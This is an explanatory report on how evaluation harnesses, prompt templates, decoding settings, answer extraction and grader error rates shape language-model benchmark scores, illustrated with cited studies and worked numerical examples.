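# How the evaluation harness and the choice of probes decide what a language model evaluation tests

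## What a harness and a probe are, and how they produce a score

In a language model evaluation, software sends inputs to a model, collects the replies, grades them and combines the grades into a score. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and companies, governments and researchers use them to compare models or to judge whether one is safe enough for some purpose. The score depends on how the test is run as well as on the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a model that scored 90% on a test of social bias and 99% when the same questions were asked without answer options and graded by a different method.

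### The parts of an evaluation

Evaluators do not yet share one vocabulary. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, opened a draft guide for public comment. In its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge" and asks which terms the field should standardise. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international measurement network of nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" to mean a single set of tasks. According to a footnote, others call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the testing as a whole.

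A *benchmark* usually means a fixed set of tasks and a rule for what counts as correct. An *evaluation harness* is the software, including its settings, that gives the tasks to a model, collects and grades the replies, and computes the score. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the benchmark the "what" of evaluation and the harness the "how", and treats them as separate engineering problems. A sound metric gives unreliable results when the software that computes it is fragile, and even reliable software will run a benchmark that measures the wrong thing without raising an error.

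A *probe* is a test input, or a family of related inputs, that an evaluator sends to a model to see whether it shows a given behaviour. It might be a multiple-choice question, a request for dangerous instructions, or one request in twenty paraphrases. A *probe set* is all the probes in one evaluation, together with each one's weight in the score. Interpretability researchers use "probe" to mean a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to find out what information those activations hold. Evaluation probes need no access to the model's internals.

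A *grader* turns a reply into a verdict. It can be an answer key, a keyword rule, a program that runs the model's code, or another language model (an *LLM judge*). A *configuration* is one complete set of values for the harness's settings. NAAIMES sorts these settings into task settings (how the harness presents an item and how the model may go about solving it), inference settings (how the model generates its output, such as how randomly it chooses words), and scoring settings.

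An agent is a model that works through a task in a loop, calling tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. The software that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop is called a *scaffold*. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls it an "agent harness", which is easily confused with the evaluation harness that runs the test. The article also points out that an evaluation of an agent tests the model and scaffold together. The term *system under test* covers the model along with its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), safeguards, scaffold and serving software. Which of these parts the test should include depends on who wants the score. A hospital buying a chatbot with a content filter needs results with the filter on, whereas a researcher comparing two models may want it off.

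The *construct* is the property that an evaluation is meant to measure. Evaluators can observe a model's answers to particular problems but not its "mathematical reasoning" (NAAIMES's example), so every evaluation relies on an inference from verdicts to construct. That inference can fail on a single probe. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, even though its solution was better for the user than the test's designers had expected. The verdict is right if the construct is solving the task as its designers specified, but wrong if the construct is helping the customer.

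### One probe through a run

LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source program with more than 60 built-in benchmarks, works like a typical harness for language models. Its *Concepts & Architecture* describes the steps, which an invented bias question can illustrate.

The run starts from a row in a dataset. The row holds a question, a list of answer options and the position of the correct one. A template turns the row into a prompt:

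```
Question: An older man and a younger man were waiting at a clinic.
Who could not work the booking app?
A. The older man
B. The younger man
C. There is not enough information to say
Answer:
```

The passage doesn't give a reason to pick either man, so the answer key lists C. The words "Question:" and "Answer:", the option letters and the line breaks come from the template. Another template would present the same row differently.

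Next the harness sends the model one of two main types of request. In *log-probability scoring*, the harness obtains the probability that the model assigns to each listed option as a continuation of the prompt, and counts the most probable option as the answer. The model doesn't write anything. Suppose the natural logarithms of the probabilities are −1.9 for A, −3.2 for B and −0.5 for C. The harness then counts C as the model's answer. The probabilities themselves are about 15%, 4% and 61%. The remaining 20% or so is for continuations not on the list, which the model might have produced if it were writing freely.

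The other type of request has the model generate text until it reaches a stopping point. The reply might read "The passage does not say, so C." The harness can't match that whole sentence to an answer key, so a filter, typically a search pattern, first extracts the letter. A metric then compares the letter with the key and returns a verdict of 1 or 0. If the evaluator has run the probe several times, the harness reduces the attempts to one verdict, for example by majority vote. Finally, it aggregates the verdicts over all probes, usually as a mean, and reports a standard error.

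A user can make some of these choices with one word on the command line. In LM Evaluation Harness, adding `@mcqa` to a task's name formats the dataset rows with lettered options, and adding `@generate` formats the same rows for written replies.

Scoring an agent takes more steps. The harness records a transcript of every tool call and intermediate result, and the grader may ignore the agent's final message. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

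### Five stages, and what harnesses support

Zhao and colleagues found a common sequence across a much wider range of software. They collected 57 harnesses from a curated list and a keyword search of GitHub, each with at least 500 stars (users' bookmarks) and some activity in the past year. Two of the researchers independently sorted the documentation of all 57 into workflow steps, and read source code or ran components where the documentation was unclear. The resulting workflow has five stages and nine steps, with 34 alternative ways of carrying out the steps.

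| Stage | What happens | Most harnesses support | Few harnesses support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisioning | The user installs the software and sets up access to models and data | Installation from source (100%) | Ready-made containers that reproduce the whole environment (21.1%) |
| Specification | The user chooses the system under test, the inputs, and the references or judges | Prepared datasets (91.2%); reference answers (91.2%) | Interactive agents (28.1%); inputs sampled from real use (7.0%) |
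| Execution | The harness runs the inputs through the system | Batches of inputs (94.7%) | Multi-step interaction (31.6%) |
| Assessment | Graders score each reply and the harness combines the scores | Rule-based scoring (89.5%); averages and similar statistics (96.5%) | Estimates of uncertainty (22.8%) |
| Reporting | The harness presents the results | No single method passes 45.6% | Automatic alerts when a score drops between runs (8.8%) |

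These percentages describe what the software can do, which may differ from what evaluators use. The sample also covers harnesses for computer vision, robotics and speech, so the figures are not specific to language models. Still, some of the missing features affect how far a reader can trust a score. Only 13 of the 57 harnesses can attach a margin of error, and only four can draw their inputs from real traffic, so the probes nearly always come from a dataset assembled in advance.

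The same researchers then studied what goes wrong with these harnesses, using 19,638 issue reports that users and developers had filed up to 6 January 2026. They labelled 377 reports by hand, calibrated a language model classifier against those labels, and used it to sort the rest. Of the total, 16,560 concerned running evaluations. The specification stage, where a harness has to connect to outside models, datasets and judges, accounts for 41.4% of these. The most frequent causes are missing features (24.3%), poor documentation (20.3%) and missing checks on inputs or outputs (17.2%).

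Errors in the scoring code make up 8.3% of all classified issues and 25.9% of those at the assessment stage. The counts don't measure severity, and they probably understate how common these errors are. Users promptly report a failed installation because they see an error message, but a wrongly computed metric often looks plausible, and users find the fault only when they compare the number with an independent result.

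Two harnesses can also give the same model different scores when neither is broken. Zhao and colleagues cite users who got different scores for the same model on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, from LM Evaluation Harness and OpenCompass. The two harnesses used different prompt templates and scoring logic.

### The score as a function

A compact notation keeps these influences apart. Let *m* be the model, *c* the configuration and *P* the weighted probe set. The score is

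S(m, c, P) = Σᵢ wᵢ · E[ g(xᵢ, Yᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is a probe and wᵢ is its weight, and the weights sum to 1. Yᵢ is *m*'s reply to xᵢ under *c*. The grader g, which is part of *c*, returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. E is the average over repeated attempts, since replies vary from run to run. According to NAAIMES, the way providers batch requests can make replies vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from word choice. A real run estimates S from a limited number of attempts. Evaluators concerned with risk may replace the weighted average with a worst-case statistic, and that choice is also part of *c*.

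In the MMLU discrepancy, *c* changes while *m* and the benchmark's questions stay the same. Two trivial models, one that complies with every request and one that refuses every request, show the effect of *P*. Gringras tests refusal with 125 safe and 125 unsafe prompts from the XSTest benchmark, plus 250 difficult but safe prompts from OR-Bench. A model passes by answering a safe prompt or refusing an unsafe one. On the XSTest prompts alone, both trivial models score 50%. On the combined set, the model that always complies passes 375 of 500 prompts, or 75%, and the model that always refuses scores 25%. A reader who saw only the combined result might think the first model was fairly well calibrated.

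A margin of error does not account for this kind of dependence. If a model scores 90% on 1,000 equally weighted probes, the usual standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1000), or about 0.95 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 88% to 92%. This calculation treats the probes as a random draw from a larger pool of similar ones and holds *c* fixed, including the template and grader. A different template could therefore move the score well outside the interval, even if the interval was calculated correctly.

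Suppose now that two developers publish scores for their models, m₁ and m₂, each under its own setup. The gap between the two numbers splits as follows:

S(m₁, c₁, P₁) − S(m₂, c₂, P₂) = [S(m₁, c₁, P₁) − S(m₂, c₁, P₁)] + [S(m₂, c₁, P₁) − S(m₂, c₂, P₂)]

The left bracket compares the two models under the same setup, and the right bracket compares m₂ with itself under two setups. A reader cannot tell from the published numbers alone how much of the gap comes from each bracket.

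Testing both models under c₁ and P₁ makes the right bracket zero, but the left one still depends on the evaluator's choice of setup. A prompt that suits m₁ may suit m₂ badly, and NAAIMES observes that an evaluator learns little from a poorly suited prompt about what a model could do with a better one. Readers of any reported score should therefore ask how much of S is due to *m* and how much to *c* and *P*.

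### What "trustworthiness" bundles together

The question is harder for trustworthiness than for, say, arithmetic, because trustworthiness is not one construct. A *trustworthiness score* is a summary number that combines results on several properties, commonly truthfulness, bias, refusal and robustness. Gringras's study uses four benchmarks of this sort, and each counts a different act as safe:

- On BBQ, the bias test, the safe choice is "unknown" wherever the passage does not settle the question.
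- On TruthfulQA it is the factually correct option.
- On the XSTest and OR-Bench prompts it is to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.
- On a set of opinion questions it is to resist agreeing with whatever the user has just said, a habit that researchers call sycophancy.

Gringras accordingly treats the pooled result as "a summary index rather than a single construct".

An index needs weights, and an evaluator can set them by accident. The four sets contain 800, 817, 500 and 500 items, so averaging over all items gives bias and truthfulness 62% of the weight only because their datasets are larger. A hypothetical model that scores 90% on bias, 80% on truthfulness, 90% on refusal and 30% on resisting sycophancy would get 75.4% averaged over items, and 72.5% if the four benchmark scores were averaged equally. Someone who sees only one of these averages can't tell that the model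 scored 30% on resisting sycophancy.

NAAIMES advises evaluators to identify the sub-components of a construct and measure them separately, which would avoid the problem. But this guidance only partly applies here, because it doesn't cover refusal testing or "propensity" evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Much of a trustworthiness score comes from these two types of evaluation.

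NAAIMES also warns that automating grading pushes evaluators towards constructs that a machine can score easily. A program can immediately check whether a model picked option C in the clinic question, but it is much harder to grade whether the same model would treat an older patient worse over a long conversation. Gringras notes that most of the popular safety benchmarks are multiple-choice.

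## How the question is put and how the answer is read

Even for a multiple-choice question, one of the easiest probes to automate, the evaluator has to decide how to word the prompt, how the model should reply and how the harness will find the answer in the reply. Each decision changes what the model has to do to pass.

### Wording, examples and options

The *prompt template* describes the task and the form of the answer, so the model has to interpret the template before it can answer. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and found templates that mostly tested this interpretation. The template for CyberMetric, a test of security knowledge, tells the model always to reply in the format "ANSWER: X", where X is the chosen letter. Google's Gemma-4 copied the X itself on 404 of 500 questions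 and scored 4%. Another benchmark, SecEval, tells models to select "the correct answers", but the wording of some questions suggests there is only one. On the 927 questions with several correct answers, eight of the models each gave a single letter between 10% and 33% of the time, and SecEval gives no credit for a partly correct answer.

Evaluators often use few-shot prompting, which puts a few example questions and their answers ahead of the real question. According to Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (2023), a model given an example is less likely to answer with a word outside the listed options. Examples can also change how a model works through a question. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) cites Wei and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that examples with written-out reasoning substantially improve results in arithmetic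 and commonsense tasks. Kojima and colleagues then drew out reasoning with a short trigger phrase and no examples. A few-shot score therefore depends partly on how well the model picks up a pattern from its prompt. If every example in a bias test had the answer "not enough information", a model could pass by copying that answer.

To answer with a letter, a model also has to match its answer to a label. Some models favour a certain label or position whatever the content, which is called selection bias. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and picks A whenever it doesn't know. If A is correct for a quarter of the remaining questions, the model scores 70%, and if A is correct for half of them, it scores 80%. The style of label matters too. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, where switching from lettered to numbered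 options completely reversed the ranking of four open models.

An evaluator can also leave out the answer options. The model then has to produce an answer instead of recognising one, and it can no longer score 25% by guessing among four options. On a bias question, the option "not enough information" may prompt a cautious answer that the model wouldn't otherwise have given. But one model in Gringras's study scored higher on bias without the options.

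### Temperature, length and extraction

At a *temperature* of zero, the model always takes the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), which is called greedy decoding. At 1.0, it samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. A run at zero tests one typical reply, while repeated runs at a higher temperature test the range of replies users might see. A harmful reply that appears one time in ten at 1.0 may never appear at zero.

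Temperature can also determine whether a model answers in the required format. CyberMetric's paper specifies a temperature of 1.0, but its released program doesn't set one and decodes greedily. Berriche and colleagues ran both versions. Primus-Merged, a model specialised in cybersecurity, scored 17.2% with greedy decoding and 57.2% with the documented settings, and the verdict on its answer changed for 274 of 500 questions. With greedy decoding it often continued the text of the instructions instead of answering, so the 40-point gap is weak evidence of what it knows about security.

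Harnesses also limit the length of a reply, with a maximum number of tokens or a *stop sequence*, a string that ends the reply when it appears. If the limit is too low for a model that reasons at length before answering, the test measures brevity. RedSage-Bench ends a reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produces a line break in its opening reasoning, so it returned empty replies and scored 0%. With the stop sequence removed and enough tokens to finish, it scored 85.9%. SecEval allows five tokens, but the service used to access GPT-5.4 requires a limit of at least 16. All 2,189 requests failed, and the harness then searched the error messages for answer letters and reported a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

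Finally, the harness has to extract an answer from the reply, so the model has to put its answer where the harness looks. RedSage-Bench computes several metrics on the same replies. Primus-Merged scored 0.3% on a metric that requires the reply to match the answer exactly and 80.0% on one that requires the reply only to begin with the answer, because it usually gave a letter and then continued in prose. Evaluators also have to decide how to score replies that contain no readable answer. In one task from CTI-Bench, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. Its score is 100% if the harness drops unreadable replies and 0.2% if it counts them as wrong.

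A strict output format can make a task harder. According to *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 have almost the same accuracy on hard mathematics problems, 89.3% and 88.7%, but their accuracy differs sharply when they have to follow format constraints.

### One question under three scoring rules

The clinic question from the previous section can show how the scoring rule alone decides a verdict. Its options are "A. The older man", "B. The younger man" and "C. There is not enough information to say", and C is correct. The probabilities in this example are invented and all belong to one model.

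Suppose first that the harness compares the probabilities of the letters. With the same natural log probabilities as before (−1.9 for A, −3.2 for B and −0.5 for C), it records C and the model passes. This rule tests only whether the model assigns C a higher probability than A or B, and ignores anything else the model might have written, such as a refusal.

Now suppose that the harness compares the probabilities of the full answers, letter and text together. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the harness adds their logarithms. To keep the sums simple, let each word be one token, and let the model give every word after the letter a probability of about 67%, whose logarithm is −0.4. Options A and B have three words after the letter, and C has seven:

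- A: −1.9 + 3 × (−0.4) = −3.1
- B: −3.2 + 3 × (−0.4) = −4.4
- C: −0.5 + 7 × (−0.4) = −3.3

The harness records A, and the model fails only because the correct answer is longer. If the harness divides each sum by the number of tokens, the averages are −0.78, −1.10 and −0.41, and the model passes again. On a bias test with a long "unknown" option, using the plain sum would make models look more biased than they are.

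A harness can also have the model write a reply and extract a letter from it. Suppose the correct answer is C and the model replies, "Neither A nor B is named, so C." The model passes if the search pattern takes the last option letter, but if the pattern takes the first, it finds A and the model fails even though it reasoned correctly.

### Three versions of MMLU

A well-known case from 2023 involved these same rules. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, ran a public leaderboard of open models using LM Evaluation Harness. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper, which had used code adapted from that of MMLU's creators at Berkeley. Hugging Face then ran a set of models through the original Berkeley code, the leaderboard's version from January 2023, and the version in Stanford's evaluation suite HELM.

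All three used the same questions and put five worked examples in the prompt. The templates differed slightly. For instance, LM Evaluation Harness left out an opening line that named the topic and added the word "Choices:" before the options. The scoring rules differed more. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM had the model generate its most probable next token and marked the answer correct only if that token was the correct letter. LM Evaluation Harness compared the probabilities of the full answers.

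| Model | Original code | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B scored 7.8 points higher than Falcon-40B under the original code but 3.9 points lower on the leaderboard. The full-answer rule lowered the scores of the strongest models and raised those of the weakest, some of which scored close to chance under the other two rules. HELM and the original code gave nearly the same results, probably because the worked examples made a letter the most likely next token, so allowing other tokens made little difference.

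The comparison doesn't separate the effect of scoring from that of the templates. Hugging Face doubted that any one version was best. The original code, for example, restricts the model to four letters, which may help weak models too much. The maintainers of LM Evaluation Harness later changed its MMLU code to match the original.

### Default settings on GPQA Diamond

Evaluation libraries still differ in their defaults. In December 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how four of them run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The default temperature was 0.0 in LM Evaluation Harness for models reached through an API, 0.5 in OpenAI's simple-evals and Groq's openbench, and 1.0 in the code that OpenAI released with its gpt-oss models. The prompts in LM Evaluation Harness and simple-evals included an instruction to think step by step, while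 those in the other two did not.

Epoch AI then ran gpt-oss, set to a high level of reasoning, with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Repeated runs with the same setup varied by about as much. At a score of 77% on 198 questions, the standard error of a single run is about 3 points, so two independent runs would need to differ by about 8 points to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. A test of this size could easily miss a real effect of a few points. Epoch AI thinks prompts usually have a small effect on modern reasoning models in simple benchmarks like this one, though not in tests of agents.

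### A common harness for cybersecurity benchmarks

In September 2026 Berriche and colleagues reported much larger effects. After finding the faults described above, they reran all eight cybersecurity benchmarks through one harness of their own. They kept the questions and answer keys, and standardised nine fields wherever the task allowed. The input fields were the prompt template, chat formatting, decoding, output limit and stop sequences. The scoring fields were the extraction rule, the scoring rule, the treatment of unreadable replies and how scores were combined. The common setup used greedy decoding, no stop sequence and an LLM judge to extract and grade answers, and it counted unreadable replies as wrong.

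The table shows the average score of the ten models before and after. The last column is the Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the order stays the same, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | Mean score, original setup | Mean score, common harness | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-CS | 68.8% | 83.0% | −0.47 |
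| SecEval | 39.3% | 71.4% | 0.03 |
| SECURE | 72.7% | 88.2% | 0.65 |
| CTI-Bench | 45.7% | 47.0% | 0.64 |
| AthenaBench | 48.0% | 58.3% | 0.42 |
| CyberMetric | 59.4% | 92.3% | 0.73 |
| RedSage-Bench | 75.2% | 84.6% | 0.71 |
| SecBench | 59.8% | 81.9% | 0.50 |

After standardisation, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. GPT-5.4 is the exception, although its published score of 0.3% on SecEval would have ranked it last before standardisation and its score of 82.0% ranked it first afterwards. On MMLU-CS, the computer security part of MMLU, all four models specialised in cybersecurity fell by three to seven places, while the general-purpose Gemma-4 rose by six. A company choosing a specialised model from the original ranking could have been misled. On CyberMetric, scores ranged from 1.0% to 96.8% before standardisation and from 85.2% to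 96.2% afterwards, so most of the apparent difference in knowledge came from the setup.

The researchers resampled the questions 5,000 times, and every shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. These shifts are therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were selected. The researchers didn't measure how much the results vary when the models answer the same questions again.

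The common harness is itself a configuration, and its choices favour some models. Berriche and colleagues list four choices that could defensibly have been made differently, including the decision to score written replies. On RedSage-Bench, switching from written replies to log-probability scoring raised Gemma-4's score from 45.7% to 86.6% and lowered Qwen3.6's from 85.9% to 59.2%. The harness couldn't use log-probability scoring for GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 because the services that host them don't supply the necessary probabilities.

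### The dispute over prompt sensitivity

Researchers disagree about whether results like these show a weakness in models or a fault in the tests. The early evidence for a weakness came from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats for a prompt by changing only its separators, spacing, capitalisation and item numbering. They then took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, tried ten random formats on each, and kept the worked examples and their order fixed. Their measure was the spread, the highest accuracy minus the lowest:

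spread = maxᵢ m(pᵢ, D) − minᵢ m(pᵢ, D)

Here pᵢ is a format, D is the dataset and m is the accuracy. The median spread was 7.5 points, and for LLaMA-2-13B the spread reached 76 points on one task. Larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points, changing the format had a 14% chance of putting it at least two points behind.

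Hua and colleagues replied that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring, which Sclar and colleagues had mainly done by ranking the probabilities of the valid answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates, most of which varied the wording, and compared conventional scoring with an LLM judge that read written replies. With log-probability scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across templates. The standard deviation was 28 points, and it fell to 0.5 points with the judge. For four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 with log-probability scoring to 0.92 with the judge. A judge isn't always necessary, since a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave equally stable rankings on a mathematics benchmark.

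*My Answer is C* (2024) reports that the probability of a reply's first token is often a poor guide to what instruction-trained models write, and that scoring by it is more sensitive to prompt format than scoring by the written answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust to changes in the prompt, except for Mistral, whose first-token and written answers agreed and were about equally robust.

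These results support scoring written replies, but they don't show that the prompt has no effect. On the multiple-choice tests, Hua and colleagues changed both the way the model answered and the way they graded it, so their comparison can't isolate the effect of rigid matching. A model's average score can also stay steady while its individual answers change. When human annotators graded Gemma-2's replies to 50 GPQA Diamond questions, the replies were all correct or all incorrect across the 12 templates for only 52% of the questions. With the judge grading, the rank correlation on that benchmark for the same four open models rose only to 0.50.

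The cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues tests this more directly. They applied one extraction rule to replies from both the original setup and the common harness, then changed the rule while keeping the replies the same. On five of the eight benchmarks, changing the replies reordered the models more than changing the extraction rule did. On AthenaBench, the rank correlation was 0.34 when only the replies changed and 0.99 when only the extraction rule changed. The two setups differed in output limits and decoding as well as prompts, so prompt wording alone may not explain the reordering.

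Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested newer models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, changing the prompts in ways that leave the correct answer the same. They asked the models to write the letter of their answer. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the clean prompt to the worst variant of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and similar word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added personas or emotional phrases | Paraphrases |
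|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Part of the disagreement seems to be about different kinds of change. Paraphrases did little harm to three of these four models, which fits the findings of Hua and colleagues. Extra quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by more than 20 points but barely affected GPT-5. Word-level noise harmed every model. These figures probably overstate the effects somewhat, since each is the worst of several variants and comes from single runs, where replies vary anyway. Even so, a single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step raised its accuracy, but word-level noise still lowered that accuracy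 by an average of 2.4 points, down from 2.8.

Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt. Let Y be 1 if the model answers question D correctly under prompt variant P, and 0 if it does not. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term on the right-hand side of the equation measures how much questions differ in difficulty, and the second measures how often the verdict on a question changes with the prompt. If a model is given two questions in four prompt variants each, and gets one question right every time and the other right twice, the total variance is 0.1875. Difficulty accounts for 0.0625 of this and the prompt for 0.125, or two thirds. In the actual experiments, the prompt's share was roughly half for most open models and more than about a quarter for the commercial ones, whose total variance was lower.

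Many differences in setup have little effect on the scores of the strongest recent models. In the cybersecurity audit, the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed by less than one point between decoding settings on CyberMetric and between extraction rules on RedSage-Bench, where some open models' scores changed by tens of points. But a strong model can still score very low if a limit stops it from replying, which is why GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on SecEval.

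Most of this evidence comes from tests of knowledge and reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, treats format sensitivity in safety tests as a possible effect that researchers still need to test. But *My Answer is C* questions the reliability of log-probability scoring, especially where models are likely to refuse. A refusal rarely begins with an option letter, so a harness that compares only the letters will record an answer even when the model would have refused to give one.

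## How replies are graded

The simplest way to grade a reply is to match a letter to an answer key. Many probes require something that can't be matched to a key, such as a refusal, a working program or a changed booking, so the evaluator needs a grader that can interpret the reply or check its effects. Any grader can pass replies that should fail and fail replies that should pass, but the typical mistakes depend on the type of grader.

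| Grader | How it reaches a verdict | Typical wrong pass | Typical wrong fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Compares the answer with a stored one | The key is wrong and the model makes the same mistake | The answer is right but in another form |
| Keyword rule | Searches for phrases such as "I can't help" | The model apologises, then gives the dangerous instructions | The model refuses in words that aren't on the list |
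| Trained classifier | Applies a pattern learned from labelled replies | A harmful reply is unlike the training examples | A harmless reply discusses an alarming subject |
| LLM judge | Compares the reply with written criteria | A small violation is buried in a long transcript | The layout of the reply is unusual |
| Program tests | Runs the model's code and checks the results | The tests leave part of the task unchecked | The tests require a detail that the task never mentioned |
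| Final state | Compares a database or file system with the expected result | The agent broke a rule along the way but left no trace | A different but valid solution leaves a different state |

The direction of a grading error also depends on the probe. Suppose a keyword rule counts any reply containing "I'm sorry" as a refusal. If the model apologises and then explains how to make a weapon, the rule makes it look safer than it is. If a user asks how to cope with a bereavement and the model says it is sorry before giving good advice, the rule makes it look overcautious. Keyword rules can make enough of these errors to reverse a safety comparison.

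### From error rates to a score

Suppose an evaluator sends a model harmful requests and counts each time it complies as a failure. The grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of acceptable replies that it flags by mistake. The evaluator can then expect to see

observed failure rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

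If the model really fails 5% of the time, and the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the result is

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.04 + 0.0475 = 0.0875

The evaluator reports a failure rate of 8.75%, although the true rate is 5%. The grader misses a fifth of the real failures, but it also flags some acceptable replies as failures. Because acceptable replies are 19 times as common as failures, these wrongly flagged replies make up more than half of all the replies it flags.

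*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true failure rate at which false positives and misses cancel out. It equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate, which for this grader is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%. The grader overstates the failure rate of any model whose true rate is below 20% and understates it for any model above that. A model that fails half the time would have a reported failure rate of 42.5%, and one that never fails would have a reported rate of 5%. The grader also understates improvement. If a developer halves the true failure rate from 5% to 2.5%, the reported rate only falls from 8.75% to about 6.9%.

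An evaluator who knows the two error rates can solve the equation for the true rate, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example this gives (0.0875 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 5%. In practice the evaluator has to estimate the error rates by having people label a sample of replies, which may need to be large. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. The evaluator then needs about 200 human labels to get a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of replies. An interval that wide could not distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 2.5%.

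### When the errors depend on the model

The example so far assumes fixed error rates, but a grader may misjudge one model's replies more often than another's because the models write differently. Suppose the model above, with a true failure rate of 5% and a reported rate of 8.75%, is model A. Model B fails only 3% of the time, but it explains its refusals at length. The grader catches 80% of B's failures and mistakes 10% of its acceptable replies for failures, so B's reported rate is 0.03 × 0.80 + 0.97 × 0.10, or 12.1%, and the safer model looks worse. If the evaluator corrects both results with the error rates measured on A, A's rate becomes 5% and B's 9.5%, which widens the gap even though B is safer.

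*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that this can happen with real judges. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and two larger models judged the answers. The table gives Youden's J, the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information.

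| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3 than Qwen 2.5. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates produced a confident estimate that put the wrong model ahead. The correction divides by J, so when J is small, any mismatch in the error rates has a large effect. Uncorrected verdicts also put the wrong model ahead in mathematics, where Mistral Large's raw verdicts showed a gap of 4.6 points, while the models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points in the opposite direction.

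Lee and colleagues favour this correction partly because it remains valid when the mix of correct and incorrect replies changes. That holds only if the judge's errors depend solely on whether the reply is correct, and on the biology questions they clearly depended on the model too. Fiedler therefore advises measuring a judge's errors separately on each model before trusting a comparison, but this requires much of the human labour that a shared correction saves.

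### Stress tests for LLM judges

A judge that agrees with human graders on a sample of ordinary replies may still misgrade unusual ones. In March 2026, researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, released software that tests for this, described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026). The software takes replies with a known verdict and alters them. Paraphrasing a reply, changing its length, or adding blank lines, spaces or indentation should leave the verdict unchanged, while other rewrites are meant to flip it. The software also submits exact copies to check whether the judge grades them consistently.

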